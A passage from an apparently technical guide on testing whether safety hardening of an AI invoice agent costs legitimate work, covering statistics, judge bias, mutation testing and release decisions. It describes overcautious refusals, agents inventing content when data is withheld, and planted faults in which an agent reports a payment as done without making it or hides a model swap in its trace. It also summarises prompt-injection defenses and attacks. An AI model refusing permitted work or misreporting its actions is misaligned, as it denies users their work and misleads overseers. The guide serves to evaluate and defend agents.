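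The same correction applies if the team reports which groups met the margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed coding models on 542 tasks with a 3-point margin. After Holm's correction, non-inferiority was significant at one model size (p < 0.001) but just missed the 5% level at two others (p = 0.051 for both).

If the company accepts the hardened agent only when every group meets its margin, it doesn't need to correct for testing several groups, because one bad group is enough to block the change. But a harmless change can then easily fail. With five groups and 80% power in each, an agent that has lost nothing passes all five only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 271 pairs per group instead of 149.

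### Losses in a small group

The regression suite included extra invoices from vendors with several similar open orders, because a random sample could easily miss the filter's effect on them. A non-inferiority test needs the same oversampling. If such invoices make up 2% of the total, the agent could fail on all of them and lose only 2 points overall, so a large random sample would correctly show that it meets a 5-point margin.

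These invoices therefore need their own margin and sample. A random sample would have to include about 7,450 invoices to find 149 of them, so the team should select them from the order system instead.

Even if the team finds no losses in a small targeted group, the loss rate could still be above zero. If each invoice has a probability r of being lost, the chance of losing none of n independent invoices is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Zero losses in 60 invoices therefore rules out a rate much above 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 invoices with no losses.

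*The Same Zero* (2026) compares two sets of defenses for agents, both of which reduced successful attacks to zero. The agent completed all 20 benign scenarios with the first set and none with the second. Twenty scenarios are enough to show that the second set severely degrades benign work, but the failure rate with the first could still be as high as about 14%, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of such work.

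### Stopping early

A team that checks an ordinary test repeatedly and stops as soon as the bound dips below the margin will accept bad agents more than 5% of the time, because each check is another opportunity for a bad agent to pass by luck. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that accounts for checking after every run. *AgentAssay* uses it to decide whether an agent's success rate is still, say, 90% or has fallen to 80%.

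The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. A success is slightly more likely at 90% than at 80%, so it adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. A failure is twice as likely at 80%, so it adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. With error rates α = 5% and β = 10%, the tester accepts that the success rate is still 90% when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), about −2.25, and concludes that the rate has dropped when the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05), about 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and each failure cancels about six successes.

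Bhardwaj illustrates the saving with this example, but the published numbers don't match the formulas beside them:

| Number of runs | Given in the text | From Bhardwaj's formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test | 109 | 190 |
| Sequential test, true rate 90% | 52 on average | 54 on average |
| Sequential test, true rate 80% | 34 on average | 54 on average |

The sequential test checks one agent against fixed rates, so it also shouldn't be compared with the 190 runs, which come from a formula for comparing two samples. A fixed-size test of the same question needs about 102 runs, and Wald's method saves a little under half of them.

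Bhardwaj's experiments show a larger saving of 78%, from 100 runs to 22. Every agent passed every task in these experiments, which Bhardwaj also used for behavioral fingerprints. The test passes an agent soonest when every run succeeds, so 78% is close to the best case. If an agent's true success rate were about 85%, midway between the two hypotheses, the test in the example would take about 80 runs on average.

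### AgentAssay's three verdicts

AgentAssay can return pass, fail or inconclusive. When it checks a single version of an agent against a minimum success rate, it returns pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate is at or above the minimum. In Bhardwaj's example, the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and pass after 200. This check uses the logic of a non-inferiority test, with a fixed minimum in place of the original agent.

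The rule for comparing two versions works differently. Here δ is the smallest loss that matters:

- Fail, if the loss is statistically significant and the measured loss is at least δ.
- Pass, if the loss is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a loss of δ.
- Inconclusive, in all other cases.

AgentAssay's power requirement prevents the worst misuse of small samples, which is treating a failure to detect a drop as evidence that there was none. With 200 runs per version, a 90% baseline and a δ of 5 percentage points, power is only about 45%, so AgentAssay would correctly label the invoice test inconclusive.

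But the pass rule is weaker than a non-inferiority test with the same margin. With Bhardwaj's β of 10%, an agent whose true loss is exactly δ can pass up to 10% of the time, compared with 5% in the non-inferiority test. For example, about 746 runs per version give 90% power to detect a 5-point loss. If the measured loss is 2.6 points, it is not quite significant and the agent passes, although the upper bound on the loss is about 5.3 points, which is above the 5-point margin.

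The fail rule has a different flaw. When the true loss is exactly δ, chance puts the measured loss below δ about half the time. The rule can therefore fail the agent in only about half of such tests, not the 90% stated in Bhardwaj's theorem. With the planned number of runs, about 10% of the tests would pass and 40% would be inconclusive. If there is a real loss smaller than δ, it becomes statistically significant with enough runs, and the verdict then stays inconclusive no matter how many more runs the team adds.

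The company can keep the three verdicts and base all of them on the confidence interval for the loss. The agent passes if the whole interval is below the margin and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the team needs more runs.

### When a model does the scoring

The calculations so far assume that every check is right. That is reasonable when code compares order numbers, but a model that judges the agent's reports will make mistakes. Let q₁ be the share of good runs that the judge accepts, q₀ the share of bad runs that it rejects, and θ the agent's true success rate. The judge then accepts this share of runs:

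θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If the judge has the same error rates on both agents, the measured loss equals the true loss multiplied by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1. A judge that accepts 90% of good runs (q₁) and rejects 80% of bad ones (q₀) has a J of 0.7, so a true loss of 6 points would be measured as 4.2. More runs would only narrow the confidence interval around 4.2, and with enough of them the hardened agent would wrongly appear to meet a 5-point margin.

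Drug trials have the same weakness. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial that is bad at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This increases the risk of a false success in a non-inferiority trial, but not in a trial meant to show that one drug is better.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction. People label a sample of runs to estimate q₁ and q₀, and the tester then calculates:

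θ = (judged pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the judge above, a judged pass rate of 83% corresponds to a true rate of 90%. The correction also divides the uncertainty by J, so when J is 0.7 the team needs about twice as many runs for the same precision, and it also needs the labeled sample.

Judges may also make errors at different rates for the two agents. Suppose the true success rates are 90% for the original agent and 86% for the hardened one, and the judge accepts 90% of successful runs from both. Suppose it also accepts 20% of the original's failed runs but 50% of the hardened agent's, perhaps because the hardened agent's reports sound more careful. The judge would then accept 83.0% of the original's runs and 84.4% of the hardened agent's, so a 4-point loss would look like a 1.4-point gain.

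Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two judges made it look 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Applying one shared correction to both models increased the estimated gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, still in the wrong direction. A method that used labeled answers from each model separately got the direction right but overstated the gap at 13 to 15 points.

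Fiedler advises testers to estimate J separately for each model and to weaken their claims when the values are low or far apart. The accounts team should therefore have a clerk who doesn't know which agent wrote which report label a random sample from both agents. If the judge is much more lenient with the hardened agent, the clerk may have to score the reports instead.

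## Planting known faults to find out what the tests miss

A larger sample helps only if the tests can detect the loss. The accounts team can check this by damaging the agent on purpose and running the whole test set on the damaged version. If the tests pass an agent that leaves every payment reference blank, they would also pass one whose safety filter blanks them.

Programmers call this mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971. A tool makes one small change to a program and reruns the tests. If any test fails, the tests have caught the planted fault. Suppose a payment program asks for approval when an invoice is above $10,000, and the tool changes "above" to "at or above". Both versions pass tests with invoices of $9,000 and $11,000, so the programmer learns that the suite needs a test with an invoice for exactly $10,000. The mutation score is the share of planted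 faults that the tests catch, leaving out faults that don't change the program's behavior.

### Fault operators for agents

An agent's behavior depends on much more than code. AgentAssay therefore has 12 operators, or recipes for planting a fault, which change four parts of an agent:

| Part | Operators |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a key word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text, delete an instruction |
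| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the tool list, put misleading information in a tool's description |
| Model | Swap in a model of similar ability, or an older or weaker one |
| Context | Cut the input short, add irrelevant documents, reorder the documents |

A good agent should cope with some of these changes. Bhardwaj expects swapping in a synonym to make little difference and deleting an instruction to make a large one.

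In ordinary mutation testing, any change in output counts as a catch. An agent's output changes anyway, so AgentAssay counts a fault as caught if at least one of these happens on at least one task:

- The verdict changes, for example from pass to fail.
- The success rates differ by a chosen minimum amount, and the difference is statistically significant.
- The outputs or the traces differ significantly in some other way, such as the number of steps.

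If each of 50 independent tasks has a 5% false-alarm rate, the last condition would wrongly flag an unchanged agent 92% of the time. The accounts team should therefore include a fake fault, which is an unchanged agent that goes through the same procedure under a different label.

Some planted faults change nothing, and no general method can identify all of them. AgentAssay therefore presumes that a fault is harmless if a set number of runs shows no significant difference. But if a tester used the same runs to decide whether the tests had caught the fault, every missed fault would count as harmless and drop out of the calculation, so the score would always be 100%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the presumption can inflate the score.

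The method also requires many runs. Testing 12 faults on 50 tasks, with 20 runs of each task per fault, takes 12,000 runs. Bhardwaj calculates that using 30% of the operators and halving the runs by stopping early would reduce the total by 85%, which would leave 1,800 runs in this example.

Bhardwaj has not published detection rates for these operators, and the 86% figure for behavioral fingerprints did not come from planted faults.

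### A test with 1,084 planted faults

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) did measure how often tests catch planted faults. They took ten systems in which several agents hand work to one another, made 1,084 versions with one fault each, and ran the agents 29,601 times on GPT-4.1 mini, an old model. They compared three small test sets. One imitated a developer's quick check of the agents nearest the start of the workflow, one imitated a task-success benchmark, and one was a random tenth of all possible tests. The table covers four of the 14 kinds of fault and shows how often each test set caught them.

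| Planted fault | Quick check | Task-success tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a tool that an agent needs | 97% | 65% | 62% |
| Make a tool return errors or malformed data | 73% | 26% | 11% |
| Clear an agent's instructions | 38% | 32% | 27% |
| Allow a tool that an agent must not use | 62% | 57% | 49% |

A blocked tool is easy to catch because the agent fails on the first task that needs it. Missing instructions are much harder to catch, so tests may miss the damage when hardening rewrites the prompt. The last row covers lost protection, which tests often miss because an agent seldom tries a forbidden tool even when nothing blocks it.

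These percentages leave out faults that had no visible effect on any relevant test, including 18 of the 80 faulty tools and 10 of the 47 cleared instructions. Such faults were about a fifth of each group here, whereas *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes them as a negligible share in ordinary programs. The quick check caught 30% of the cleared instructions when all 47 are counted.

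Kahani and Bagherzadeh also ran a full test set, with a test for every agent, tool, restriction and handoff. It scored 100% only because they left out every fault it missed.

Some of the catches may be due to chance. A fault counted as caught if at least two of three runs differed from the original system's usual run in their steps or in whether the agent completed the task. If an unchanged system departed from its usual steps in 30% of runs, this rule would produce a false catch in 22% of tests.

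### Six faults that imitate hardening

General operators are a useful start, but the accounts team mainly needs to know whether its tests would catch the damage that hardening tends to do. It could plant these six faults:

| Fault | How to plant it | Hardening that might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse 5% of tasks at random | Replace one run in twenty with a polite refusal | An overcautious classifier |
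| Drop one field | Blank the payment reference on its way to the payment tool | An output filter |
| Skip the final check | Remove the tool and the prompt line for comparing the price with the order | A permission limit |
| Use a weaker model | Send every request to a smaller model, but keep the original name in the trace | Model routing |
| Degrade one subject | Use the weaker model only when an invoice mentions chemicals | A classifier for dangerous subjects |
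| Report completion without acting | End the run before the payment call and write "Paid" in the report | A blocked tool call that the agent describes as done |

The hidden Fable 5 safeguard was a narrow degradation like the one in the fifth row. Ready (2026) objected in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the safeguard's boundary was unclear, because even small companies now train their own models, as Ready had done for a travel app. A realistic version of the fifth-row fault should therefore also affect some invoices near its boundary, such as those for cleaning products.

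The way a tester plants a fault affects which checks can catch it. In the last row, the run has no payment call, so the honest-report invariant fails. If the tester instead made the payment tool return "success" without scheduling anything, the trace would contain an apparently successful call, and only a check of the payment schedule would reveal the fault.

Where possible, ordinary code should plant each fault and log every time the fault takes effect. The team then knows when the fault was active without having to infer it from the results. The reviewers should not see this log.

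### Calculating a detection rate

The detection rate for a fault is the share of complete tests that catch it. A complete test includes the sampling, the runs, the checks and the rule for deciding whether something is wrong. If the team repeats the test 20 times and catches the fault in 14, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. If the same procedure flags the unchanged agent in 5 of 20 tests, some of the 14 catches are probably false alarms.

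For simple faults, the team can calculate how often a test will catch them. Suppose the original agent never refuses a payable invoice and the tester investigates any refusal. If the fault makes the agent refuse 5% of payable invoices at random, a test of 20 such invoices catches it 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a test of 50 catches it 92% of the time.

A test can catch a planted fault without rejecting the agent. If the agent otherwise succeeds 90% of the time, random refusals on 5% of tasks lower its success rate by 4.5 percentage points. That is within a 5-point margin, so a non-inferiority test may rightly accept the agent. To check that the test rejects bad agents, the team has to plant a fault that causes a loss larger than the margin.

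Each planted fault needs its own detection rate, because an average depends on which faults the team chose. If only 1% of invoices mention chemicals, a random sample will rarely reveal a fault that affects only those invoices, even if the tests reliably catch the other five faults. If the team instead tests 60 invoices that all mention chemicals, a fault that spoils 30% of them would cause about 18 failures.

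### Why a fault goes undetected

A missed fault can mean several things, and the log of when the fault acted helps to tell them apart:

| What the records show | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The fault never acted | No task reached it | Add tasks that do |
| It acted, but the end state and report stayed correct | The tasks were too easy, or the fault is harmless | Try harder tasks before deciding |
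| The end state or report was wrong, but every check passed | No check covers the error | Add a check |
| More runs failed, but not significantly more | Chance variation hid the loss | Run more tasks |

The blank payment reference belongs in the third row. The company's regression suite compares only the vendor, amount and order, so the damaged agent would pass all 50 tasks, and would still pass if the suite had 5,000. Adding one line of code to check the payment reference would catch the fault every time.

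After fixing a gap, the team should plant a related fault, such as blanking the due date, because the tests may catch only the faults it has already planted.

### Which method catches which fault

In this table, E marks a judgment that draws on an experiment with another agent or model, and R marks one based only on reasoning.

| Fault | Regression suite | Original and hardened side by side | Metamorphic relations | Invariants |
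|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random refusals | Yes, with enough runs (E) | Yes (E) | Yes, because both runs rarely refuse together (R) | Only with a progress condition (R) |
| Blank field | Only if a check reads the field (R) | Yes, unless normalization removes the field (R) | No, because both runs leave it blank (R) | Only if a condition covers the field (R) |
| Skipped final check | Only on invoices with a wrong price (R) | Yes, in the tool calls (E) | Only if a pair changes the price (R) | Only if a condition requires the comparison (R) |
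| Weaker model | Only if the tasks are hard enough (E) | Shows a change, but reviewers must find the harm (E) | Unreliable (E) | Only errors that break a condition (R) |
| One subject degraded | Only if the suite includes the subject (R) | Only if the inputs include it (R) | Yes, if a pair adds the subject to an ordinary invoice (R) | Only errors on that subject that break a condition (R) |
| False report of completion | Yes, from the end state (R) | Yes, from the end state (R) | No, if the agent always does it (R) | Yes (R) |

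Two findings support the entry for refusals. AgentDojo's benign-utility score fell when a classifier stopped harmless runs, and Dai and Wang's reviewers found needless refusals by reading traces from both versions of an agent. The entry for the skipped check is based on Kahani and Bagherzadeh's work with blocked tools. Three results support the weaker-model entry. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the score on Terminal-Bench but barely changed it on SWE-bench Pro, switching models quickly changed a coding agent's actions in Gonuguntla's experiment, and the most consistent model in de Zarzà and colleagues' study was not the best. These experiments used different agents and tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

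The methods also differ in what they require:

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | The clerk's answers are right, and old tasks resemble new ones | Clerk time for every task | Problems with new kinds of input |
| Side by side | The original agent still runs and mostly does good work | Runs of both agents, and time to review disagreements | Errors that both agents make |
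| Metamorphic relations | The related inputs really should give related results | Pairs of runs, and expert approval of each relation | Consistent failure |
| Invariants | The conditions are right and the trace is complete | Time to write the conditions, then very little per run | Any error that the conditions don't cover |

For a single hardening change, the side-by-side comparison is the best place to start, because nobody has to predict what form the damage will take. Invariants should come next. They take so little work to check that they can run on every live invoice, including rare kinds that no test sample contains. The regression suite is smaller, but it can catch an error that both agents make. Metamorphic relations take more thought to design, and they are the easiest checks for an agent to pass while doing bad work. They are most useful when the original agent is no longer available,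 or when the team suspects a particular cause, such as a filter that reacts to one word.

### Errors that a set of tests provably misses

Adding more methods reduces the blind spots but can't remove them all. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove this for a narrower problem. They study language models that turn a written planning problem into a mathematical one, with a quantity to maximize or minimize and constraints such as "use at most 200 trucks". A standard program called a solver then finds the best plan. The mathematical version can run without error and still describe the wrong problem.

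Their tests change the numbers and check how the best result changes. Allowing more trucks, for example, can't make the best plan worse, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. If the result gets worse, the formulation must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. None of 326 correct formulations failed the tests. An earlier method, which flags a formulation when a large change in a limit moves the result by less than 5%, flagged 54.9% of the same formulations. A correct formulation can fail that test because the company has more trucks than it needs.

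Li and Hai then planted 6,947 errors of 11 kinds, and six of those kinds appear here. They ran the tests once with access to the correct formulation, which helps establish when a test applies, and once without it.

| Planted error | Caught with the correct formulation | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize instead of minimize, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% |
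| Leave out a constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| Make one number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Double the whole quantity being optimized | 0% | 0% |
| Add a constraint that never matters in the tests | 0% | 0% |

They had predicted the zeros. Doubling the whole quantity doubles every result, so comparisons between results don't change. The best plan doesn't change either, so the error is harmless. The added constraint goes undetected because any test's verdict depends only on what the tester observes. If the constraint never affects a tested case, the faulty formulation produces the same observations as the correct one.

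That argument applies to agents too. If two agents behave alike on every tested input, those tests can't distinguish them, however differently they behave on other inputs. An agent that passes every test on office supplies is therefore not guaranteed to handle invoices for chemicals correctly.

An error in a single number can go undetected by every test that varies only that number. If a cost is ten times too large, raising it still moves the result in the right direction. Swapping the numbers of two interchangeable products, which should leave the best result unchanged, revealed nearly all the errors of this kind that Li and Hai caught. Similarly, an invoice agent that always pays the amount before tax would pass a test of whether doubling the quantity doubles the payment, but comparing the payment with the invoice total would reveal the error.

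Detection of omitted constraints fell from 42.9% to zero because, without the correct formulation, the tests' expected results were based on the faulty one. Any constraint missing from the faulty formulation was therefore also missing from the expected results. The accounts team would make the same mistake if it used the masked email to decide what the agent should have done.

Optimization theory proves how any correct formulation must respond to a change in its numbers, but agents have no comparable supply of relations that are certain to hold. For example, the head of accounts has to decide whether a trade newsletter in the inbox must leave a payment unchanged, and may overlook an exception. An agent's behavior also varies between runs, so a single violation of even a correct relation may be an occasional slip.

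Even in optimization, proof still requires judgment, because someone has to interpret the problem correctly. When a language model interpreted the problems, the tests flagged 155 of 562 formulations that had produced the right answer. Li and Hai traced 76.8% of those flags to the model's misinterpretations rather than to faults in the formulations.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A test set could catch every planted fault and still miss real damage that takes another form. Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the idea that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Bhardwaj uses it to prove a lower bound on the chance of catching a real regression:

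Pr[caught] ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

Here τ is the mutation score, δ is the size of the real loss, and δ₀ reflects the average effect of one planted fault. With a mutation score of 80% and a real loss equal to δ₀, the bound is about 51%. But the proof assumes that the coupling effect holds, which Bhardwaj says nobody has confirmed at scale for agents.

For ordinary software, there is good evidence that tests that catch planted faults also tend to catch real ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites studies that found this in Java projects and in production systems at Google. Faults that people design by hand may be less representative. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites earlier research which found that hand-designed faults can make a test suite look worse at catching faults than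 it is. A low detection rate on the six invoice faults might therefore understate how well the tests catch real faults.

Ahmed and colleagues studied neural networks, which are closer to agents. They took 86 real bugs, planted faults in the repaired versions and measured how often an input that exposed the planted fault also exposed the real bug. For the most realistic kinds of fault, it typically did so about 60% of the time. Faults in the training data or training program generally matched real bugs better than direct changes to the finished network did, coming out ahead for 56 of the 86 bugs with ties counted in their favor. For the invoice agent, this suggests planting the cause of an error, where possible, rather than the error itself. A filter that masks digits may lead the agent to guess, search or give up, while code that overwrites the order number produces only one of those errors.

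The team can answer the objection most directly by using real incidents as planted faults. It can put the Claude Code malware notice into its agent's file-reading tool, or add the length limits that Anthropic withdrew in April 2026, and see whether its tests detect the damage. It can do the same with any earlier version of its agent that caused trouble.

Old incidents can be hard to reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues cite one study that reproduced only 3.48% of the neural-network faults reported on GitHub, and another that reproduced 52% of the faults in curated collections. A company that saves every version of its prompts, filters and tool settings should be able to reproduce a much larger share of its own incidents, unless the provider has withdrawn the model.

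Past incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only faults that somebody noticed. They wouldn't include a filter that has misdirected a few payments a month for a year without anyone finding out. The company therefore also needs invented faults, especially narrow ones that users are unlikely to report.

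## Deciding whether to ship, narrow or withdraw the safety change

Once the accounts team knows which faults its tests catch, it has to use the results to decide whether to release the hardened agent or to narrow or withdraw one of the safety measures. Shukla and colleagues' hardening pipeline automates much of this decision, but its published results show what a person still has to check.

### Up to ten rounds of patching and testing

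The pipeline works as follows:

1. An analyzer ranks the possible leaks in the source code, and a modifier patches the riskiest ones.
2. A validation module replays every attack that worked in an earlier round. It then tries new ones, with four attempts per type of attack in each round.
3. The module also runs benign requests, which a language model has written, and records any that the application blocks or fails.
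4. The modifier receives both sets of results. A successful attack calls for a stronger patch, and a benign failure suggests that a patch is too strict.

The loop ends when a round produces no successful attacks and no benign failures, or after ten rounds. Shukla and colleagues tried it on five applications, which all completed every benign task before hardening. The attacks in this table pressure the agent with claims of urgency or danger, and they were the most successful type in every application.

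| Application | Attack success before | Attack success after | Benign success after | Benign success without the validation module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 34.7% | 0% | 100% | 93.5% |
| HR assistant | 51.0% | 0% | 76.9% | 68.4% |
| Candidate hiring | 26.7% | 0% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| Trip planner | 44.7% | 0% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Network monitoring | 58.4% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 95.6% |

The security gain is large. For network monitoring, the reduction in the success rate of the pressure attacks is 87%, slightly less than the published 91%, which comes from adding up the success rates of different types of attack.

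Shukla and colleagues describe the patches as compatible with the applications' intended behavior, but the HR assistant lost almost a quarter of its benign tasks. The loop is supposed to continue while benign tasks fail, so the HR assistant was not ready for release by the pipeline's own criteria. Either the loop used up its ten rounds, or its benign tests missed failures that appeared in the final measurement.

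The size of that loss is uncertain because the researchers don't say how many benign requests they used. Ten successes in 13 requests would give a score of 76.9%. If there were only 13 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 46% to 95%.

The last column shows results without the validation module. Attack success rose in all five applications, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Benign success fell by 6 to 9 points in four of them, which suggests that running benign tasks and feeding back the failures protects legitimate work.

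Shukla and colleagues report two benign success rates for the fully hardened network monitoring application, 91.0% and 100%, and don't explain the difference. Without validation the rate was 95.6%, so network monitoring is an exception only if the 91.0% figure is correct. If 100% is correct, removing validation lowered benign success there too.

### Successful runs with invented content

The researchers also compared their pipeline with a modified version of FIDES. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, which tracks data from untrusted sources and hides it from the main model behind a label. The model can pass the label to a tool without reading the contents, or have a separate model with no tools extract information from the contents. Before each tool call, FIDES checks whether untrusted data could have influenced the call,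 and blocks it if a policy forbids that influence.

In this table, an unsupported output is one that contains content the agent had no basis for:

| Application | Benign success, modified FIDES | Unsupported outputs, modified FIDES | Benign success, pipeline | Unsupported outputs, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HR assistant | 38.5% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% |
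| Candidate hiring | 0% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 4.8% |
| Network monitoring | 90.0% | 91.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Trip planner | 80.0% | 100% | 100% | 7.2% |

When the modified FIDES withheld data, the agents often made something up. The comparison is weak evidence against FIDES itself, because Shukla and colleagues don't say what they modified. The original software sends the model a message when it blocks a call, so the agent can try another approach. Without that message, agents would probably make things up more often.

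The table also suggests that a run could count as a success even if its output was unsupported, so an itinerary with a made-up hotel would apparently pass. With the modified FIDES, the trip planner succeeded in 80% of runs, yet every output was unsupported. In network monitoring, the success and unsupported-output rates add up to 181%, so at least 81% of runs were both. The trip planner in the researchers' own pipeline always succeeded but invented something in 7.2% of runs.

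Shukla and colleagues do not say who or what judged whether each benign run succeeded in the five applications. A model wrote the requests, so they came without confirmed answers, and the validation therefore has the oracle problem too. A repair loop can fix only the benign failures that its judge detects. If the accounts team used such a loop and counted every completed payment as a success, payments against the wrong order would pass in all ten rounds, and nothing would prompt the modifier to change the masking filter.

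### How much lost work a safety gain can justify

Costa and colleagues tested the original FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. This table shows the share of benign tasks the agent completed with no attack present:

| Setting | No protection | Policy checks alone | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
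| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Both protected versions stopped every attack, once the researchers corrected cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Task performance fell sharply, but Costa and colleagues argue that business, banking and medical systems need guaranteed protection. Training and filters only make attacks less likely to succeed. Many of the task failures were also intentional. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior that prompt injection exploits.

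Shukla and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a defense that refuses benign work "merely relocates failure" from unsafe actions to lost tasks and invented answers. They call this unacceptable in production.

Part of the disagreement is about how many times an attacker can try. If someone can send the company a thousand emails, a defense that fails once in a thousand attempts may not be good enough, and a guarantee is very valuable. The other part is about what happens to the lost tasks. Losses are much easier to justify when they are visible. An accounts team could tolerate many invoices waiting in a clerk's queue, but few payments made silently against the wrong order.

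A company should report security and task completion separately. In AgentDojo's Slack setting with attacks present, Shukla and colleagues' pipeline raised task completion from 50% to 90% compared with the benchmark's default defense, but lowered resistance to attack from 100% to 80%. Averaging the two scores would show a 10-point improvement and hide the increase in successful attacks.

Subtracting one percentage from the other would also mean nothing because they are shares of different things. Benign success is a share of ordinary work, which arrives every day, while attack success is a share of attacks, and the company doesn't know how many of those it will receive. If 20 invoices a month come from vendors with several similar open orders, and the filter misdirects 40% of those payments, the company will have 8 wrong bookings a month. The head of accounts can estimate what those bookings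 cost, and the security team can estimate the harm from a leaked account number.

### Rules to settle before testing

The company needs at least two thresholds, a limit on attack success and a margin for lost benign work. It should write both down before anyone sees results, along with the size of the tests and any error that blocks release by itself, such as a payment to the wrong vendor. The results then lead to a decision:

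| Attack success | Loss of benign work | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | Within the margin | Begin a staged release |
| Within the limit | Above the margin | Find the measure responsible and narrow it |
| Above the limit | Within the margin | Strengthen the measure and repeat both tests |
| Above the limit | Above the margin | Withdraw the measure and try another kind |
| Either one inconclusive | | Run the extra tests planned in advance |

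The last row needs a stopping point, or the team will keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. The team could plan one extra batch of invoices and use a 2.5% error rate for each of the two analyses, so the total risk of accepting a bad agent stays within 5%. If the result is still inconclusive, the company can use the hardened agent only if a clerk approves its payments.

Bhardwaj proposes a similar rule for automated releases. AgentAssay deploys a version that passes, blocks one that fails, and sends the decision to a person if the results are inconclusive or the tests exercised too few of the agent's tools and possible paths. For routine use, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per task and says this is enough to detect a drop of 15 percentage points. By Bhardwaj's formula, though, detecting a drop from 90% to 75% with 90% power takes about 106 runs of each version. With 30 runs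 of each, a fixed-size test would miss that drop more than half the time.

A delay also carries a risk that it wouldn't for an ordinary software update, because an attacker can still exploit the original agent until the company hardens it. However, the company doesn't have to hold back all three safety measures because one is in doubt. It can release the permission limit while it works on the filter, provided it has tested that combination.

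### Cheapest tests first

The team can save money by running tests in order of cost and stopping as soon as one reveals a serious fault:

1. Run the masking filter alone on last year's emails and count how often it hides a valid order number. This needs no model calls and would expose the fault in minutes.
2. Check the invariants on old traces of the original agent, so that the team can correct any faulty conditions.
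3. Run the 50-task regression suite and a first set of attacks on the hardened agent.
4. Run both agents on this month's ordinary invoices and on a separate sample from vendors with several similar open orders.
5. Use metamorphic relations if the cause of a loss is still unclear.

Steps 1 to 3 can only provide reasons to block a release. Approval depends on the fourth step, which needs enough test cases to rule out a loss larger than the margin. The earlier test of 200 invoices, for example, could not rule out a loss of 7.6 points.

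The cost of that step varies widely. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Yet Bhardwaj's own 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about three cents each. The company should measure the cost of a few of its own runs before deciding how much testing it can afford.

### Removing one measure at a time

If the hardened agent loses too much benign work, the team has to find out which measure is responsible. It can remove each measure in turn, leave the others in place and rerun the affected tasks, as Anthropic did with lines of its prompt in April 2026. These invented results are for 60 invoices from vendors with several similar open orders:

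| Version | Paid against the correct order |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 57 |
| All three measures | 36 |
| Without the prompt rule | 35 |
| Without the permission limit | 37 |
| Without the masking filter | 56 |

The filter is clearly responsible. The one-invoice differences could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that the prompt rule helps or that the permission limit hurts.

This method can fail when two measures cause the same loss independently. Suppose the prompt rule also stopped the agent from using any order number it found in an email. Removing only the filter would reveal the number, but the agent still wouldn't use it. Removing only the prompt rule would leave the number masked. Neither removal would restore the payments, so neither measure would appear to cause the loss. Testing the original agent with each measure added by itself would expose the problem. With three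 measures, this requires only three more versions, which together with the five in the table cover every possible combination.

The team should do this only in a test environment, because each removal reopens the weakness that the measure was meant to close.

### Narrowing before withdrawal

A safety measure that worsens an agent's task performance may still be worth keeping in a narrower form. The results for FIDES show how much the form can matter. With policy checks alone, the agent read everything, and the software then blocked many of its later actions because untrusted text might have influenced them. FIDES hid the untrusted text from the agent, so fewer actions needed blocking. The agent completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average with FIDES than with policy checks alone, and neither version let an attack through.

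In the travel setting, however, FIDES did much worse than the policy checks alone, partly because GPT-4o had trouble using the labels. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. A company that tries a narrower design therefore has to test it with its own model.

The accounts team has several ways to narrow its filter:

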